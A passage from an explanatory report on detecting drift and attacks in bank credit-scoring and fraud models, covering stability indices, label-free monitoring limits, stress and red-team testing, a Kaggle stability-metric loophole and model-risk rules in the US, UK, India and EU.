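| 4 | 20% | 24% | 0.007 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 20% | 28% | 0.027 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.084 |

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means that the population is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher is a major shift. This population has a PSI of 0.084, so it counts as stable. But if the default rates in the five bands are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%, the overall rate has risen from 4.0% to 4.8%, or by almost a fifth. The PSI would be the same if the shares had moved the other way and the overall rate had fallen to 3.2%.

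If each band still holds 20% of applicants but its default rate doubles, to 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 18%, the overall default rate doubles from 4% to 8% while the population stability index (PSI) is zero.

### Where the thresholds come from

The limits of 0.1 and 0.25 are rules of thumb from credit scoring practice. They aren't derived from statistical theory, and they vary between firms. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) calls 0.2 a common industry heuristic and raises it to 0.25 for credit data.

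Fixed limits also don't adjust for sample size. Even if nothing has changed, a PSI with B bands averages about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of new and baseline cases. A small lender with ten bands, 100 new applications and a very large baseline should expect a PSI of about 0.09 from chance, with values above 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 applications and five bands, chance would rarely push the PSI above 0.001, so a value of 0.01 would be strong evidence of a real shift even though it is conventionally classed as stable. A PSI at least as high as the 0.084 in the table could arise by chance about 8% of the time with 100 applications, but practically never with 10,000.

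A significance test takes sample size into account, but with enough data it flags shifts that don't matter. Solozobov cites a study of supply chain models in which every test for a changed distribution was highly significant and none of the changes mattered in practice.

Solozobov's test on 1.37 million LendingClub loans shows that PSI can be only weakly related to defaults. Solozobov trained a logistic regression on loans from 2008 and left it unchanged for ten years.

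| Year of loan | Default rate | PSI of scores | PSI of six inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13% | 0.014 | 0.506 |
| 2011 | 15% | 0.243 | 1.402 |
| 2013 | 16% | 1.029 | 1.890 |
| 2015 | 20% | 0.615 | 1.436 |
| 2017 | 27% | 0.817 | 1.683 |

In 2009 the population stability index (PSI) of the inputs was far past its limit, while the PSI of the scores had hardly moved. Between 2013 and 2015 both PSIs fell, although the default rate rose. Solozobov combined these two measures with two others based on the model's confidence in its predictions. From 2012 on, all four were over their limits, so the combined alarm stayed at its maximum and could not respond to anything new. Few lenders would keep a model for ten years, and Solozobov calls the design a stress test, but any alarm with a fixed baseline will eventually have this problem.

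### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a change in risk

A monitor without labels depends only on the inputs, even if it uses the model's scores, because the model calculates those from the inputs too. If P(X) stays the same, the monitor's output has the same distribution as before, whatever has happened to P(Y|X). A test with a 5% false alarm rate would still go off only 5% of the time if every borrower's risk had doubled. More data or a better algorithm can't change this. Deng's proof about automatically approved payments, described earlier, uses the same kind of argument.

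Solozobov reversed the labels of up to 25% of the loans in the LendingClub data and left the inputs unchanged. None of the four measures changed, nor could they have, because none of them uses labels. Solozobov presents the test only as a check that the software worked properly.

Criminals who imitate ordinary customers can evade a fraud model while barely changing its population stability index (PSI). For example, a firm might handle a million payments a month, 1,000 of them fraudulent, with a model that puts 1% of all payments in the top risk band, including 800 of the frauds. If the criminals change their methods and all 800 frauds fall into lower bands, the top band shrinks from 1% to 0.92% of payments. The PSI is then only about 0.00007, although the firm has stopped catching the 80% of frauds it used to catch. With a million payments, a shift of this size is too large to be chance,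 but a public holiday could easily cause a larger one. The fraud team would also receive fewer alerts, which it might mistake for a fall in fraud.

### Early outcomes and random samples

The most direct remedy for the delay in outcomes is to get some of them sooner. A lender can count the borrowers who are 30 days late after three months and use that count to project the one-year default rate. If 0.8% of earlier borrowers were late at that point and 3.2% defaulted within a year, the lender multiplies by four. A new group with 1.2% late would have a projected default rate of 4.8%. This assumes that the factor of four stays the same. The projection would be too low if there were a payment holiday, and too high if a shock made the same people default sooner. Early reports of payment fraud disproportionately involve the frauds that are easiest to notice.

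Another remedy is to approve a small random sample of the cases the model would refuse. If the model would refuse 2,000 applicants a month and the lender approves 1% of them, it makes 240 such loans in a year. If it expects 15% of them to default, chance alone could put the observed rate anywhere from about 10% to 20%, so a true rate of 30% would stand out. At a loss of €5,000 per default, the expected 36 defaults would cost €180,000, less the interest from the other borrowers. The lender would still have to wait a year for the outcomes, but it would learn about people who are otherwise missing from its data.

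Payment firms can also check a random sample of the payments they approved. Because fraud is rare, the sample must be large. With a fraud rate of 0.1%, investigators who check 10,000 payments will find about ten frauds, and if the rate doubles they will find about 20. If the firm treated 17 or more frauds as a sign that the rate had risen, it would have a false alarm in about 3% of samples and would miss the doubling in about 22%.

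### Proxy signals and second models

A firm can also watch for indirect signs of drift. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, sorts these signs into seven kinds and rates how well each would respond to different types of drift. The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Signal | Response to new inputs | Response to new risk for the same inputs | Delay | Main weakness |
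|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Strong | None | Minutes to hours | Scores can stay the same while risk changes |
| Distribution of inputs | Strong | None | Almost none | Many shifts are harmless |
| Uncertainty of predictions | Moderate | Weak | Almost none | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Disagreement between models | Moderate | Moderate | Almost none | Models can share the same error |
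| Review rates and complaints | Weak | Moderate | Days to weeks | Staffing and policy affect them too |
| Early outcomes | Weak | Moderate | Days to weeks | The speed of reporting can change |
| Substitute labels, such as card network alerts | Moderate | Moderate | Almost none | Attackers can target their source |

Solozobov tested the first three on 590,540 online payments made over 182 days. Together they detected artificial changes to the inputs in every 30-day window but missed every change that did not affect the inputs. The study did not test the other four signals, which might help with concept drift.

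Estimating a model's accuracy from its own confidence is circular. If a model predicts that 4% of borrowers will default and 8% do, an estimate based on its predictions will still put the default rate at 4%.

Disagreement between the live model and a second model can reveal odd combinations of inputs that a PSI for each field would miss. Solozobov's LendingClub paper recommends this check against attackers who imitate normal inputs, and describes how the payment company Adyen runs "ghost" models alongside the live one to see where they diverge. But if both models are fixed, their disagreement depends only on the inputs, so it can't reveal a change in risk while P(X) stays the same. For that, the second model has to be trained on newer labels than the first. A fraud model retrained on last month's investigations could do this, but retraining a credit model would still mean waiting for outcomes.

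The same study scores the available evidence from 0 to 1, using a weighted average of how many outcomes the firm knows, how recent they are, how reliable the model seems, and how closely the data resemble the reference period. A penalty lowers the score if too few outcomes are known or reliability is too low. If the four values are 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, Solozobov's weights for fraud give an average of 0.66. The 0.3 for known outcomes is half of the required 0.6, so the penalty halves the score to 0.33, below the minimum of 0.5.

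In a simulation in which the labels stopped arriving, this number was 0.418 after 60 days if there was no drift and 0.242 if there was concept drift. The firm could not have measured that difference at the time, since the inputs were the same in both cases. The 0.418 is more useful in practice because it means that old labels alone can leave a firm with too little evidence that its model still works, though the exact figure depends on the chosen weights.

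### Checking every day

A firm that runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Sequential tests avoid this problem by combining the evidence as it arrives. A lender testing whether its default rate has risen from 4% to 8% can start at 1 and multiply by 0.08/0.04 = 2 for every default and by 0.92/0.96 ≈ 0.96 for every loan that is repaid. If the rate is still 4%, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the lender checks.

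If eight of the first 100 loans default, the product is about 5. If eight of the next 100 also default, it rises to about 26, and the alarm goes off after roughly 200 loans. This calculation requires loan outcomes. A sequential test on the inputs alone controls false alarms in the same way, but it misses the same changes as any other monitor without labels. Neither of Solozobov's papers applies a full test of this kind. The LendingClub paper multiplies its alarm levels from year to year and uses the limit of 20, but without the guarantee that normally comes with it.

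### A faster detector from American Express

Card companies handle so much data that some drift tests take too long to run. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method from American Express. The method splits the training data, a reference set and the new data into small batches. It measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a batch of new data, and a paired t-test checks whether the two distances differ on average. With 100 batches of 100 cases each, the method using one of the distance measures takes about 10,000 times less computation than a standard test that reshuffles all the data 100 times.

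The table shows how often each method missed a change in experiments on artificial data with 100 features. The first three columns cover versions of the new method that use different distance measures, and the last covers an older test that checks each feature separately.

| Change in the data | KL divergence | Maximum mean discrepancy | Earth mover's distance | Each feature separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
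| Every average rises by 0.04 standard deviations | 91% | 1% | 89% | 0% |
| Every variance rises by 5% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Features become slightly correlated (0.07) | 0% | 3% | 90% | 98% |

No method did well on all three changes. The figures compare methods with similar computing time, so the last method could use far more cases. The bottom row matters most for fraud because criminals may copy the usual range of every field without copying how the fields relate to each other. A firm that monitors one field at a time would probably miss this.

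Tan and colleagues at American Express also trained a classifier to combine the tests. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 58% for the best single test, but it was trained and tested on the same kinds of artificial change. Its false alarm rate was also higher, at 9% instead of 4%. They did not report results on card data, and they state that no method can detect a pure change in P(Y|X) without labels.

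### A warning in March 2007

Once some outcomes are known, a firm can do better than count errors. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, monitor how the model's parameters would change if the firm refitted it. In a logistic regression, they subtract the predicted PD from each borrower's outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and multiply the result by each input. The resulting list of numbers is called the score vector and is unrelated to a credit score. If the model is right, each number averages zero.

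Suppose half of a lender's borrowers rent and half own their homes, and the model gives both groups a probability of default (PD) of 4%. Later, 6% of renters and 2% of owners default. The overall default rate is still 4%, and so is the share of misclassified borrowers if the cut-off is above 4%. But the lender can also multiply each borrower's prediction error (1 for a default or 0 for no default, minus the PD) by 1 for renters and 0 for owners. The average of this product across all borrowers is now 0.5 × (0.06 − 0.04) = 0.01 instead of zero, which shows that renters have become riskier than the model predicts.

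Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 196,587 credit card customers of a large financial company. They trained a logistic regression on data from 2003 to 2005, used 2006 to set the alarm limits, and monitored the model from January 2007 to August 2008. They counted a default if it came within nine months of the account opening. The score vectors gave a steady alarm from about March 2007, while a chart of the model's error rate gave one only from around January 2008. The results were similar for a neural network.

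The method also showed that default had become more likely for the same inputs, a drift already visible in mid-2006. An older credit score, one of the ten inputs, should have had less weight in the model.

The ten-month lead may overstate the method's value, since the error rate is a weak baseline. The clearest change was a general rise in defaults, which a simple comparison of predicted and actual default rates might also have caught early. The default rate could also have looked higher than it was because defaulters entered the data on the day they defaulted, while other customers entered nine months after opening their accounts. If the company was opening more accounts every month, early defaulters from the larger new groups would have entered before the paying customers who joined at the same time. The evidence also comes from only one company and one crisis. The method requires a model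 with parameters that can vary smoothly, so it doesn't apply directly to the tree-based models that many banks use.

### Finding the cause of a drop

A credit model's KS statistic can fall because the model has deteriorated or because the lender has moved into a market where risk is harder to rank. In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, Wang (2026) sets out four steps for distinguishing these causes. Wang validates models at Citigroup but writes independently of the bank.

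The lender first tries to rule out chance. It resamples its old and new data many times and calculates a range for the percentage change in KS. A lender that treats a 20% fall as serious investigates only if the whole range shows a fall of more than 20%. In one of Wang's simulations KS fell by 20.5%, but the range included falls smaller than 20%, so the advice was to monitor more often and wait.

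The second step is to check the mix of products and sales channels. Wang simulated a lender with two products, one easier to rank than the other. When their shares changed from 70:30 to 30:70, KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%, a drop of 23%. After Wang reweighted the old loans to match the new mix, only a 1.5% fall remained, so the change in mix, not a fault in the model, caused nearly all of the drop.

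If a serious fall in KS remains, the third step is to reweight the old loans again, this time so that their inputs match those of the new loans. The weights come from a classifier that tries to tell old loans from new ones. In one simulation, KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%, and the reweighted old loans had a KS of 20.7%, so the change in inputs explained practically all of the fall. In another, KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but the reweighted old loans had a KS of 75.4%. When the change in inputs doesn't explain the fall, as in this second case, the lender moves to the fourth step, which is to treat the model itself as the likely cause and consider whether to repair or replace it.

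In that last simulation, Wang gave the old and new loans identical distributions of inputs, so the classifier should have had an AUROC of about 0.5. Its AUROC was 0.644, perhaps because Wang tested it on the same loans it was trained on. A lender could easily mistake such a figure for evidence of a real shift in the inputs.

Reweighting also fails if the old data contain no loans like the new ones. A fixed limit on the drop in KS can hide a real problem. In a simulation with several causes at once, KS fell by 16.5%, and 7.1 points of this came from poorer ranking within the products. A lender that investigated only drops above 20% would have missed it. All of Wang's results come from simulated data. The procedure also needs outcomes, so it can explain a drop but not give early warning of one.

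### Stable ranking, rising defaults

The procedure also starts only if KS falls, and default rates can rise a long way without KS falling. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found this pattern at LendingClub with models trained on loans from 2013 and tested on loans from 2016. They fixed the tests and limits before looking at the results, so they could not choose a favourable interpretation afterwards.

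The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, but the models ranked the 2016 loans as well as they had ranked the 2013 ones. The AUROC of the gradient-boosting model was 0.652 in 2013 and 0.659 in 2016. New models trained on 2016 loans did only slightly better, by 0.008 to 0.016. The predicted probabilities were a different matter. They were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, and adding one constant to the log-odds of every loan reduced this to between 0.5 and 3 points. (The constant came from the actual 2016 default rate, which a lender would not have known in time.)

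This looks like the prior shift described at the start, with the odds of default about 1.6 times as high for everyone. Solozobov's PSI alarm, which used 2008 as its baseline, was at its maximum throughout these years. The two studies don't contradict each other, because their baselines differ, but a lender that replaced its model at every such alarm would sometimes replace one that still ranked borrowers well.

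Shoeibi and colleagues conclude only that there is no strong evidence of large drift. To see what their tests could detect, they changed 1.5%, 4.6% and 9.2% of the labels according to a rule. They clearly detected only the largest change, and only with random forests, so the tests could have missed a moderate change in the relationship between inputs and default.

Even the rise in the default rate may be partly due to the file containing only loans that had already ended. Of 100 recent loans, 15 might have defaulted and 45 been repaid early, while 40 are still running. The file would show a default rate of 15 out of 60, or 25%. If five of the other 40 defaulted later, the final rate for all 100 would be 20%. Shoeibi and colleagues could not check this because the file does not include the length of the loans or the date when the outcomes were recorded.

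### Telling an attack from a shock

None of these methods shows whether people are changing their inputs on purpose. To judge that, analysts have to look at how the change is distributed. They can start with its speed, although speed alone doesn't settle the question. Unemployment usually affects loan applications over months, while a fraud ring can send hundreds of payments in a day. In the Coinbase data described earlier, one coordinated attack more than doubled the number of frauds within a week. But the lockdowns of 2020 changed honest customers' spending within days, and the thieves in the poisoning experiment raised their amounts over weeks.

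Concentration is often better evidence of the cause. If alerts rise by 2,000 in a week and 1,600 of the extra alerts come from a dozen devices, or if false incomes come mainly through one broker, a recession is a poor explanation. A lender can also compare its arrears with those of other lenders, since an economic shock should raise arrears across the market, while an attack may affect a single firm. But concentration can have innocent causes, such as a factory closure that hits one town or AI shopping agents that make many honest payments from a few machines, as described earlier. Criminals who know about these checks can also spread their attempts over many devices.

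A third sign is a cluster of cases just inside the cut-off. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applications and a cut-off score of 600. Normally about 1,000 applicants score between 595 and 599, and about as many between 600 and 604. After the cut-off becomes known, the first group shrinks to 600 applicants and the second grows to 1,400. A recession would move scores along the whole range and would be unlikely to create a step at exactly 600. The step would barely change the PSI, which would be about 0.0003 if the bands are 50 points wide and each of the two around the cut-off normally holds 10% of applicants.

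Such a cluster shows that people are responding to the cut-off, but not that they are lying. Some may have paid off a card to gain the last few points, and sales staff may have helped others adjust the loan amount. If the lender moves the cut-off to 620 and the cluster moves with it, that confirms that people are responding to the cut-off. To find out whether fraud is involved, the lender has to verify the incomes of random samples of applicants just above and well above the cut-off, and compare the share of false incomes in each.

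## How institutions test models in advance, and what supervisors expect

Monitoring detects a change only after it has begun, and by then a lender may have made a year of bad loans. Firms therefore also test a model before they use it, under conditions missing from its training data. They can take these conditions from records from after the training period, a past crisis or a hypothetical one, or they can ask a "red team" to simulate attacks.

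| Test | Input | Procedure | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-time test | Cases from after the training period, with outcomes | Score them with the fixed model and compare predictions with outcomes | Ranking and calibration in a later period | Conditions that have not yet occurred |
| Crisis replay | Cases from before and during a past crisis | Train on the earlier cases and score the later ones | Errors in that crisis | Other kinds of crisis |
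| Scenario test | An assumed path for the economy | Convert the path into PDs through an estimated link | PDs and losses under stress | Errors in the link |
| Reverse stress test | A definition of failure | Search for the mildest conditions that cause it | A boundary between safe and unsafe conditions | Conditions left out of the search |
| Worst-case group test | Past cases with outcomes | Search for the groups with the largest errors | Error in the worst groups | New risk for the same inputs |
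| Red-team attack | Refused or blocked cases, and the changes an outsider could make | Search for the cheapest change that flips each decision | Number and value of flipped decisions | Methods the team did not try |

### Later data and past crises

Developers often test a model on a random fifth of their data. That fifth comes from the same period and customers as the rest, so a model can pass and still fail on next year's applicants. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, warned firms of this in the slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025).

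An out-of-time test splits the data by date instead. A lender might train a model on loans from 2021 to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024, but this still overstates how well the model would perform in use. Because of the label delay, a model launched in January 2024 could have learned only from loans granted up to about the end of 2022, so a realistic test would leave the 2023 loans out of the training data.

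The result also depends on the measure. The LendingClub models that Shoeibi and colleagues trained on 2013 loans would have passed a test of ranking on 2016 loans but failed a test of calibration. Reusing test data is another problem. If developers try 20 models and keep the one that does best on the 2024 loans, those loans are no longer a fair test of that model, because the developers used them to choose it.

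A crisis replay is an out-of-time test with a crisis in the later period, such as Kiefer and Mayock's test on 2007 mortgages, described earlier. A replay may contain millions of loans but only one crisis. Lenders also can't replay a model that uses bank account data on files from 2008 that lack those fields. Records from 2020 have the fields, but payment holidays hid defaults. A replay is an even weaker test for fraud models, because the criminals in old data were adapting to the controls of that time.

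### Scenarios, forwards and backwards

A scenario test can cover a crisis that has not happened. The lender first estimates how default depends on the economy. Suppose each extra percentage point of unemployment raises the log-odds of default by 0.15. If unemployment rises by four points, the log-odds rise by 0.60, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A PD of 2% becomes 3.6%, and a PD of 5% becomes 8.8%. (The Vasicek formula described earlier does a similar job with one abstract factor for the whole economy.)

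This simple version moves everyone's odds by the same factor, so it can show that PDs will be too low but not that the model's ranking of borrowers will fail. *Validating bank risk models under trade war stress* proposes a more detailed version for tariff shocks. It estimates how tariffs affect inflation, interest rates and output, and then how these affect PDs and losses, with separate settings for each sector.

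Sector settings can change how borrowers rank by risk. If each percentage point of unemployment adds 0.30 to the log-odds of default for an exporter's employee and 0.05 for a civil servant, the same four-point rise takes the exporter's employee from a PD of 2% to 6.3% and the civil servant from 3% to 3.6%.

According to the paper, models that include tariffs forecast significantly better on data not used to fit them. But any such link is estimated from past data, so if unemployment moved by at most two points in the lender's records, the effect of a four-point rise is a guess. The PRA tells banks to assume higher model risk when they use a model outside the range of data used to build it, and gives stressed economic conditions as an example.

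A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. Suppose a lender can bear a true PD of at most 5% in band C from the earlier example, where the predicted PD is 3.9%. The odds of default would have to rise by 30% to reach that limit, which would take a 1.7-point rise in unemployment. If each point on mortgage rates adds 0.10 to the log-odds, a 2.6-point rise in mortgage rates would have the same effect, as would a rise of one point in unemployment and 1.1 points in mortgage rates. The lender can then judge which combination is most likely and how close the economy already is to it.

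The search covers only the conditions the tester thought of. For example, searching over combinations of unemployment and mortgage rates would not reveal that a payment holiday had made clean credit records less informative.

### Worst-case groups

A model with a small average error may still be badly wrong about a particular group, such as self-employed renters. To find such groups, the tester has to define them by fields known when the borrower applies. Selecting the borrowers with the largest individual errors would mostly produce a list of people who defaulted.

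Groups can also look bad by chance. Among 100 groups of 100 borrowers, all with a true PD of 4%, about five will have eight or more defaults. The tester should therefore find the worst groups in one part of the data and measure their error in another.

The result also gives an upper limit on the harm that a new mix of applicants can do. Suppose that for the tenth of applicants with the least accurate predictions, the predicted PD differs from the true one by an average of 3 percentage points. If no type of applicant becomes more than ten times as common as before, the average gap across all applicants can't exceed 3 points. This limit holds only for covariate shift. It doesn't apply if the risk changes for the same inputs, or if people apply who are unlike anyone in the data.

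### Staged attacks

In a red-team attack, employees or outside testers look for changes that would get a refused application approved or a blocked payment through. They first write down the domain constraints, including how much an outsider could change each field before a document check caught it. Published success rates range from almost zero to nearly 100%, and they depend so much on the constraints chosen that a lender can learn little from a percentage reported without them.

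The lender's financial loss is a better measure. Suppose the team takes 1,000 refused applications for loans of €10,000, is allowed to overstate each applicant's income by up to 15%, and gets 120 of them approved. If 15% of these borrowers default and the lender loses 60% of each defaulted loan, the loss is €108,000. This assumes that every applicant who could get approved by overstating their income does so. The team should also try random changes of the same size for comparison, as explained earlier.

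Teams often use SHAP to choose which inputs to attack. The PRA's slides report research in which SHAP and similar tools ranked the importance of inputs incorrectly when the inputs were correlated, as they nearly always are in real data. A team that tests only the top-ranked inputs may miss the one that an applicant would use.

A lender can also run the attack on applications from a crisis replay, to see whether stress brings more people within reach of the cut-off. Attacking a fixed model can't test for poisoning, which works through retraining, so a bank also has to simulate several rounds of attack and retraining, as Paladini and colleagues did.

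### Deciding what counts as a pass

*How High Does Your Gini Need to Be* (2026) gives a method for calculating the minimum Gini from business targets before anyone builds a model. If 10% of all applicants would default, the example operations target requires a Gini of at least 0.666, and the profit target requires at least 0.536. A regression fitted to a public set of German credit data had a Gini of 0.602, so it met the profit target but not the operations target.

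The measured Gini is uncertain too. The paper gives the model a 15% probability of meeting the operating target and an 86% probability of meeting the profit target. These figures imply a standard error of about 0.06, so the true Gini could be from about 0.48 to 0.72. A lender with a small test sample may be unable to tell whether its model meets its targets.

A minimum Gini requirement also doesn't test calibration. Kalantzaki (2025), in conference slides on common model problems, criticises teams that treat AUC or Gini as a gold standard and ignore calibration and the effect on the business.

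### A stability score and how to cheat it

In 2024 the consumer lender Home Credit made stability part of the pass mark in a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Medina and Kwong, in *Home Credit Risk Stability II*, their summary of an entry, describe about 1.5 million records with a default rate of about 3%. The organisers calculated a model's Gini for each week of the test period and fitted a straight line through the weekly figures. If the line has slope a, the score is

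mean Gini + 88 · min(0, a) − 0.5 · s,

where s is the standard deviation of the weekly figures around the line. The weight of 88 means that a declining model loses as many points as its Gini would fall in 88 weeks at that rate. A rising line earns no bonus.

Suppose a model's Gini falls steadily from 0.65 to 0.55 over 51 weeks. The mean is 0.60 and the slope is −0.002 a week, so the score is 0.60 − 0.176, or 0.424. If the entrant deliberately worsens the earlier predictions so that the Gini is 0.55 in every week, the slope becomes zero and the score rises to 0.55, although the model is worse in every week except the last.

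Entrants noticed this flaw during the contest. *Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论*, a post on the Chinese data science blog Coggle数据科学 (2024), describes the trick of making a model do worse in the first half of the test period and better in the second. The trick works only if the entrant can tell which applications come from the early weeks. The organisers announced that they would extend the contest and spend two weeks changing the test data to resemble real use more closely. They pointed out that only past results are available in production, so nobody could adjust a model's predictions to improve a future trend.

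The organisers also considered other formulas. One subtracted 0.9 times the standard deviation of the weekly Ginis from their mean. In the example, the unspoiled model would score about 0.57 and the spoiled one 0.55, so cheating would lower the score. But this formula also penalises a model that improves. Another proposal, as posted, added the squared shortfalls from the best week so far when it should have subtracted them. If two models had the same mean Gini and only one declined, the declining model would have scored higher.

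A bank's own developers could face the same temptation if validators judged their models by one formula on data the developers had seen. Validators can make cheating harder by examining the weekly figures directly and withholding some test data from the developers.

### Why a capital stress test does not answer the question

Large banks also run capital stress tests, in which they project their losses in a severe recession and check whether they would have enough capital left. Passing such a test is only weak evidence that the bank's approval or fraud model would still work in that recession.

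A capital test usually starts from the loans the bank already holds. Separate stress-testing models project how many of them will default and how much the bank will lose. The test doesn't run new applications through the approval model, so it can't show whether that model would make wrong decisions.

Errors in ranking can also cancel out in the total. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans of €10,000, half with a PD of 2% and half with a PD of 6%. It should expect 400 defaults and, if it loses 60% of each defaulted loan, a loss of €2.4 million. If its score gives each half the other's PD, the projected loss is still €2.4 million. The bank could therefore pass its capital test while continuing to favour riskier applicants over safer ones.

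Fraud losses are often too small to matter in a capital test, even when the fraud team would regard them as a disaster. If a bank with €20 billion of capital loses €100 million a year to fraud and a failure of its fraud model triples that, the extra €200 million is 1% of its capital.

In its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), the PRA asks banks with permission to calculate capital requirements from their own models to assess their stress-testing models against its general principles for models. This should make the loss projections more reliable, but it doesn't add a test of new lending decisions.

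### What the rules ask for

Rules on model risk deal with drift far more fully than with attacks.

| Rule | Status | Models covered | On drift | On attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Issued April 2026; not enforceable in itself | Statistical models and non-generative AI, mainly at banks with assets above $30 billion | Monitoring for changes in clients, data and markets; out-of-time tests as one option | No specific test |
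| UK statement SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024; supervisory expectations | All models at banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements | Tests on past conditions and plausible scenarios | No specific test |
| Indian draft guidance | Published June 2026; not final in September | All models, including decision rules and some spreadsheets | Monitoring for data drift and concept drift | Tests under manipulation and adversarial conditions; red-teaming |
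| EU AI Act | Law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 | AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not fraud detection | Accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life | Measures against poisoning and evasion |

#### The United States

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had guided American banks since 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors issued it jointly, and they state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices. One of those two other supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

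Under SR 26-2, banks monitor whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. If it doesn't, they may need to adjust or rebuild it. The agencies do not ask banks to test models against people who deliberately change their inputs.

They also leave out generative and agentic AI, which they consider too new, and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank adopted a fraud system like the one tested at Coinbase, the guidance would not cover its language model or any simple hand-written blocking rules, but it would cover a gradient-boosting model doing the same job. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools, and the OCC has announced a request for information on banks' use of AI.

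#### The United Kingdom

The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, applies to models regardless of the technology they use. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the principles to complex decision rules that don't count as models, so a bank can't assume that its fraud rules are out of scope.

SS1/23 is more specific than SR 26-2 about testing for drift. Banks should test models on real observations from a variety of economic conditions, and on plausible scenarios for changes in the economy and the customer base. They should also find the "operating boundaries" within which they expect a model to perform acceptably. The PRA defines these boundaries as the range of the data used to fit the model, but adds that they do not measure performance. A bank therefore also has to check where the model starts to fail, which may be well inside that range.

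The PRA found that some banks' policies rated every AI model as at least medium in complexity, but their records listed AI models as low. The rating determines how thoroughly a bank tests a model, so a rating that is too low can mean weaker tests. Most policies also set no numerical requirement for how often to monitor models, and the PRA suggested that every six months may not be often enough for models that recalibrate themselves.

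The same slides come closest to addressing attacks. They warn that firms often test models on clean data and then use them in "noisy, adversarial, or dynamic environments", which makes the test results too optimistic. The slides raised this for discussion and added no requirement. A small amendment to SS1/23 in April 2026 clarified that firms do not have to meet the statement's expectations to get permission to use an internal model.

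#### India

The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* is the most explicit of the three supervisory texts. It asks lenders to monitor data drift and concept drift, and to test AI models against abnormal inputs, manipulation and adversarial conditions. It also calls for red-teaming or an equivalent, particularly for models that deal with customers or generate content, and for controls against prompt injection.

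The draft covers banks, other lenders and credit bureaus, and defines a model broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that a lender uses to set loan rates. But it doesn't specify what an attacker in a test may change or how many successful attacks are too many. Two lenders could therefore run tests of very different difficulty and both report that they had done adversarial testing. In a September 2026 opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, two executives of the software firm Think360.ai wrote that the final version was still pending.

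#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four that is binding law. It classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not AI that detects financial fraud or evaluates companies for loans. Providers of high-risk systems must keep them accurate and robust throughout each system's life and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

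The exception means the Act's duties on attacks will cover credit scoring but not fraud detection, where criminals change their methods far more often. Banks still have reason to defend fraud models because they bear much of the loss, and other EU rules on payment security still apply. Whether a plain logistic regression counts as AI under the Act also remains unsettled.

### The British dispute over AI stress tests

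In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a committee of British MPs, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. The committee accused the financial regulators of a "wait and see" approach to AI. According to The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*, it wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock driven by AI. It also wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. The committee can only recommend such steps, as the law firm HFW points out in *AI in financial services*.

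Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the accusation in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she agreed that stress tests are useful and described the work already under way. The Bank is analysing scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and financial markets, and is adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. It is also developing simulations with partners abroad of AI agents that trade in financial markets, to find out when they might all buy or sell at once.

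*Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) likewise reports that the testing will focus on this herding. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, welcomed the Bank's answer "to some extent" and directed most of her criticism at the Treasury, which had not yet brought any big AI or cloud companies under the rules for critical suppliers.

In June, Breeden returned to the subject and warned that trading agents might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In October, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector.

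Both sides are concerned mainly with shocks to markets. A simulation of trading agents can't show whether a lender's score still ranks applicants correctly or whether a fraud model can withstand a new kind of attack. The public-private AI Consortium that the Bank set up with the FCA is more relevant to these questions. It is studying unusual cases that may arise as firms use AI for tasks such as credit risk assessment, and was due to publish a report in 2026.

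### Principles or prescribed tests

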